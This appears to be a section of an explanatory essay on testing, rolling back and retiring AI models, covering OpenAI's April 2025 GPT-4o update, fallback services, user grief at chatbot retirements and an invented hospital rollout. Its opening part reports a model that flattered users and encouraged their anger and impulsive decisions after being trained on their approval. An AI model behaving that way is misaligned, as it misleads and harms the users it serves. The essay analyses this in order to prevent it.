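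### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI followed many of these steps in April 2025 and still released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and new training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

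OpenAI's automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of its release tests measured flattery. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over their impressions.

The trial with users was a staged release, but a flattering model was likely to pass it because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then judged it partly by that approval. A larger trial would have had the same problem. To catch the flattery, OpenAI needed to test something that training had not rewarded, such as whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong.

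The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would:

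- add tests for flattery to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The second promise matters most, because someone had noticed the problem before the release. But testers' impressions can be wrong, and a company that blocked every update that felt odd to one of them would release very few. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release until somebody has built a test for the suspected problem. In this case, the company might have asked both versions for an opinion on a few hundred bad business plans.

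### Urgent repairs and fallback services

Some faults can't wait for weeks of testing. OpenAI's change to the system prompt was a fast, partial repair that protected users while engineers prepared the full one. Other quick measures include adding a filter, sending some requests to a different model or switching off one feature. Such changes are easy to undo, but they can do damage, as happened with the line Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt.

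A team can make its emergency route for updates safer by restricting it. One named person approves each change, engineers run a short set of essential tests, and the change expires after perhaps two weeks unless it passes the full test suite. The expiry date stops staff from using the route just to avoid ordinary testing.

If the only safe course is to withdraw a model, its users need a fallback, such as another provider's model, a simpler program or people working by hand. The previous version is a poor choice if it has the same fault or is about to be shut down.

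A fallback also has to show when it is in use. Kim found programs that responded to a model's retirement by showing an apology or an empty result, and one that identified every dog as a golden retriever. The programs' error-handling code hid the failure from anyone who could have fixed it.

Making it technically possible to switch models is also not enough. About 3% of the migrations in Kim's study involved software that already had a layer for switching between models, but 70% of those came after the shutdown. A team should test its fallback on the same cases as its main model and use it for an hour every few months.

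### Retiring a model

An overlap period like the one in the draft purchasing clause also helps customers when a provider retires a model. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice is associated with roughly 60% lower odds of migrating late, though they cover few retirements. The shutdown date also has to be firm. When Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, developers kept leaving at much the same rate, with no rush before either date. Kim suggests putting warnings in the model's responses as well as in emails, because the account may belong to a contractor who has left.

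Providers can also make it easier to switch services by letting users export their conversations, saved memories and custom instructions in a form that other services can read. Someone who has spent a year planning a novel with a chatbot could then continue elsewhere without explaining the plot again. But Wu notes that habits people have built around one model may not carry over, even if its replacement can do the same tasks.

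For people attached to a chatbot, an exported history may even prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts, mostly from five Reddit forums. People who thought they could reverse the loss often kept trying to. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot to bring a companion back, and described "this cyclical sequence of pain". People who accepted the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on, as were those who had ended the relationship themselves. Some of those who ended it may have been readier to leave anyway.

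If this is right, OpenAI may have made GPT-4o's second withdrawal harder by reversing the first, because users had reason to hope that protest would work again.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies give users a clear ending, help them move on, present role-play as practice for real conversations and direct them towards other people. In their prototypes, the companion appears as a cloud, which users know won't last. After a user has, for example, contacted a friend despite feeling anxious, the app suggests ending the relationship and reviews what the user has learned. The prototypes are only illustrations, and some users might experience the suggestion as a rejection. But a company can set a firm end date and give people time to save their conversations and say goodbye without waiting for more research.

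### A hospital's discharge summaries

An invented example shows how the methods work together. A hospital uses an AI model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The hospital sends 60 a day, and a doctor approves each one. One Monday a pharmacist reports that a summary told a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped.

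On the first day, staff check 200 recent summaries. In 40 of them the hospital had stopped a medicine, and 6 of those 40 wrongly list it as continuing. At that rate the fault affects about two patients a day, so the hospital can't wait for a new model. That afternoon the manager on duty switches off the medicines section, and doctors copy the list from the prescribing system instead. This takes three minutes per patient, or three hours a day across the hospital. The tool still drafts the rest of the letter. Staff also start checking older summaries and phoning the patients affected, because a rollback would not correct summaries already issued.

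In weeks 1 to 3, the engineers pin the current snapshot and collect the records of 300 past patients, including 60 who had a medicine stopped. Before testing, they decide that the new model must never list a stopped medicine and must not do noticeably worse for any group of patients. They run each case ten times on both models, and pharmacists grade a sample by hand to check the automatic grader. The new model never lists a stopped medicine, but for 12 patients it regularly leaves out a follow-up appointment that the old one included. The engineers add a line to the prompt and repeat the tests. The new version passes on the same patients and on 50 others whose records nobody had used.

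With no errors among 60 patients who had a medicine stopped, the true error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 5%. Rerunning the same 60 cases would hardly narrow this down, so the hospital needs cases from more patients.

In weeks 4 to 7, the new model drafts a summary for every patient, but only pharmacists see it. In the second week they find that the model used the older of two medicine lists for a patient who had moved between wards. The engineers fix this, rerun the tests and restart the two-week period. This time about 170 patients have a medicine stopped and the pharmacists find no errors, so the true error rate is probably below 2%, compared with about 15% for the old model.

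In week 8, one ward starts using the new version, and doctors still approve every letter. The ward pharmacist can stop the trial without asking anyone, and must do so if a draft lists a medicine that has been stopped. The hospital can then return to the old model, but only with its medicines section switched off, because otherwise the original fault would return. If both versions fail, doctors write the letters from a template that each ward has practised using.

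In **weeks 9 to 11**, the other wards get the update in groups. If the tool counts as a medical device, its supplier must also have confirmed by then that the approved change plan covers the update.

The hospital keeps the old configuration ready for another month and then removes it, well before the provider's shutdown date. The engineers add the case of the patient with two medicine lists to the test set so they can check the next model for the same mistake.
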